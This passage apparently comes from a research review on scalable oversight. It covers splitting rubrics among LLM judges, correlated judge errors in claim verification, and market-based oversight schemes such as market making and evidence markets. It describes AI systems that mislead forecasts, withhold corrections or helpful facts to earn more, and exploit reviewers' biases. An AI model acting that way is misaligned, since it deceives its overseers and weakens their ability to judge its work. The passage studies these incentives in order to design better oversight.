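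Sharding helps only when the list is too long for the judge. Stronger models gained nothing from it on the 22 clinical questions, and a single verifier could check 64 software patches at once without losing accuracy, because it could check each patch by reading it directly. Akinwande and colleagues also tried to improve the single call by having the model fill in a table with a quotation and a verdict for each criterion. Sharding beat this table by only 0.019 with 16 criteria, but by 0.173 with 116.

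In one comparison, judging criteria in groups of 32 reached a kappa of 0.86, while judging one criterion per call reached 0.73 and used about 23 times as many input tokens.

Dividing a checklist is a smaller change than dividing a question, because the criteria are already written. Akinwande and colleagues also let judges break a single criterion into smaller checks, which is closer to what amplification and debate require. This raised agreement by 0.118 on one dataset whose criteria split naturally into checkable parts, but lowered it in most other combinations of dataset and judge. The study supports giving each reviewer a manageable share of a checklist, but provides little support for splitting questions repeatedly.

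### Shorter rubrics show little difference

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran a similar comparison on much shorter lists, with about five criteria per piece of work. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from nine sets of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Each model judged every criterion separately, then judged all the criteria in each rubric together.

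The two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points in 16 of the 27 comparisons and differed significantly in four. The other seven comparisons were inconclusive. The largest differences favoured whole rubrics, which raised accuracy on learners' essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. But whole rubrics lowered Luna's accuracy on long answers to questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's on assistant replies by 4.5. These results fit the sharding study, because five criteria are probably too few to overload a judge.

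Although the two methods were similarly accurate, Luna changed its verdict on 24.3% of the combinations when the method changed. Some of this was random, since repeating the same whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 13.8% of verdicts. But on that sample, switching methods changed 9.5 percentage points more verdicts than repeating the requests did. An overseer who requires every criterion to hold could therefore approve a piece of work under one method and reject it under the other.

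Rao and Callison-Burch also tested whether a different kind of judge makes different mistakes. They took 84 of the most confident errors by Jev, which returns probabilities without writing text. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these cases, about twice the share expected if the errors were independent. Letting Jev handle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to one of these models saved money, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

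### Checking claims one by one

Other systems break an answer into claims and verify each one. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts rechecked 100 claims about heart treatment that a verifier had accepted, and found 95 correct. Allowing for how the researchers chose the sample, about 3.2% of all accepted claims were probably wrong.

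That error rate is low for a single claim, but if an answer contains twenty accepted claims, the chance that all of them are right is between 36% and 97%, depending on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is 52%. They may not be independent, because the experts found the same wrong heart-rate threshold in two different answers.

Disagreement between judges was a useful warning sign. Accepted claims that a second judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for other accepted claims, though these rates are based on only five errors. Agreement is less reassuring because judges can make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found that two verifiers were both wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

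The same caution applies to studies that evaluate a checklist by how well judges agree, because judges who share a mistake also agree. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced loose scores for answers to biomedical research questions with a fixed checklist for each question, which raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but it had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts. *Thomson* (2026) makes that comparison for legal answers. A single overall score correlated at only about 0.35 with the ratings of four legal experts, and judging against criteria drawn from a reference answer closed most of the gap to expert agreement.

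An overseer can also use separate scores to find where a judge is weak. In one *Autorubric* (2026) test, a judge recognized brief replies 70% of the time and wordy ones only 14% of the time, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

These results measure accuracy, agreement with experts or agreement between judges, usually one criterion or claim at a time. None of them measures coherence across the parts. Even the clinical figures in the sharding study are for the 22 separate answers, although a fixed rule combines those answers into an overall verdict on each trial. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about how well models judge the parts than about what happens when an overseer merges them.

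The way people write rubrics may be one reason. *GIM* (2026) calls for criteria whose scores do not depend on one another, which leaves few logical relations for a judge's answers to violate. *RPC-Bench* (2026) scores each aspect of an answer separately so that one odd score doesn't affect the rest. Neither precaution makes the errors independent, because a judge who misreads a passage can misjudge every criterion that relies on it.

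### Paying for arguments

In market mechanisms, participants offer arguments that move a single probability, rather than answering subquestions and combining the results. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed one such scheme, called *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a human will eventually believe about a question, and another looks for the argument that would change this prediction most. This repeats until no argument changes the prediction. The final probability should then already reflect every argument the second model could have produced.

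In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version without a human. A model stated a probability, a second copy wrote an argument to shift it, and the first copy answered again. The exchange stopped after ten forecasts, or when the last three were within 0.2 of each other. Forecasts of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled, even though 0.45 means the claim is more likely false than true and 0.60 means the opposite.

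| Model family | Average change in accuracy across five tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT | −1.0 to +2.7 |
| Qwen3 | +6.1 to +10.0 |
| Llama 3 | −0.9 to +5.0 |

Individual results varied more. Qwen3 14B gained 20 points on questions about justice, while GPT-OSS-20B lost three on questions of moral common sense.

The baseline was the model's own first answer, so the gains may come partly from extra attempts. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider ten times without a trader, much as Akinwande and colleagues gave their single judge a larger budget. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, although a trader that tries to move a forecast as far as possible has a reason to mislead.

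*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) addresses an AI system's incentive to leave out corrections. Suppose a human gives an event a 10% chance. One fact would raise this to 40%, but a second would then lower it to 20%. If the human pays according to how much the information seems to improve the forecast's logarithmic score, the system earns 0.31 for revealing only the first fact and 0.04 for revealing both.

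The *marginal value mechanism* delays payment until other AI systems have had a chance to respond. The human then uses everything revealed to estimate how much each contribution helped. If a second system supplies the correction, the human ends at 20%, which makes the earlier jump from 10% to 40% look like a mistake. The first system loses 0.05 and the second earns 0.09, so the first would have done better to reveal both facts.

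Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium, the first system gives information that no later system can gain by adding to, though this need not be the most useful information. In their counterexample, one fact points to the right choice, a second is easy to produce and misleadingly reverses that choice, and a third would restore it but is too hard to produce. The first system therefore withholds the helpful fact. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can't exceed some measure of how hard the right answer is to defend, but they have not proved it.

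They also propose a *recursive* market for existing information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A language model can inspect the offers for the buyer and return to the market for information about whether an offer is misleading. They prove that, before the offers are known, an ideal Bayesian buyer expects to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other that relies only on purchased information. They built a working server but report no experiment.

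### Who settles the bets

Many questions in oversight never get a verified answer, so an oversight market needs something other than the outcome to settle its bets.

Hubinger's proposal and the marginal value mechanism both use the human's final opinion. This rewards arguments that survive criticism, but it also rewards exploiting any bias that criticism fails to correct. If every reviewer distrusts a sound statistical method, a trader makes money by exploiting that distrust but may not by defending the method.

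Another option is to settle bets with the opinions of later traders. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design in which the market stops at random and pays each trader according to how well their forecast matched the final forecast. This design can run without anyone learning the answer, but it guarantees honesty only in equilibrium.

Hossain and colleagues propose settling bets with evidence that the traders submit. Traders who disagree about which of two AI models is better at a task submit test questions as well as bets. Once there are enough questions, the market picks a winner at random, giving better odds to the model that answered more of them correctly. For example, if model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60, one setting of the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Replacing a question that both models miss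 with one that only A answers correctly would raise this to 75%. Because each question has little influence, traders gain little by withholding evidence that hurts their side, and Hossain and colleagues prove that honest reporting is close to the best strategy.

Someone must still decide whether the evidence is valid. Hossain and colleagues give this task to a language model and let traders stake money to dispute its rulings. If the traders are also language models, they may make the same mistakes as the judge and fail to dispute its wrong rulings.

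Settling the twenty subclaims would not settle the overall claim. Even if a market priced each subclaim correctly, traders would also have to bet on the combination, and someone would have to settle that bet.
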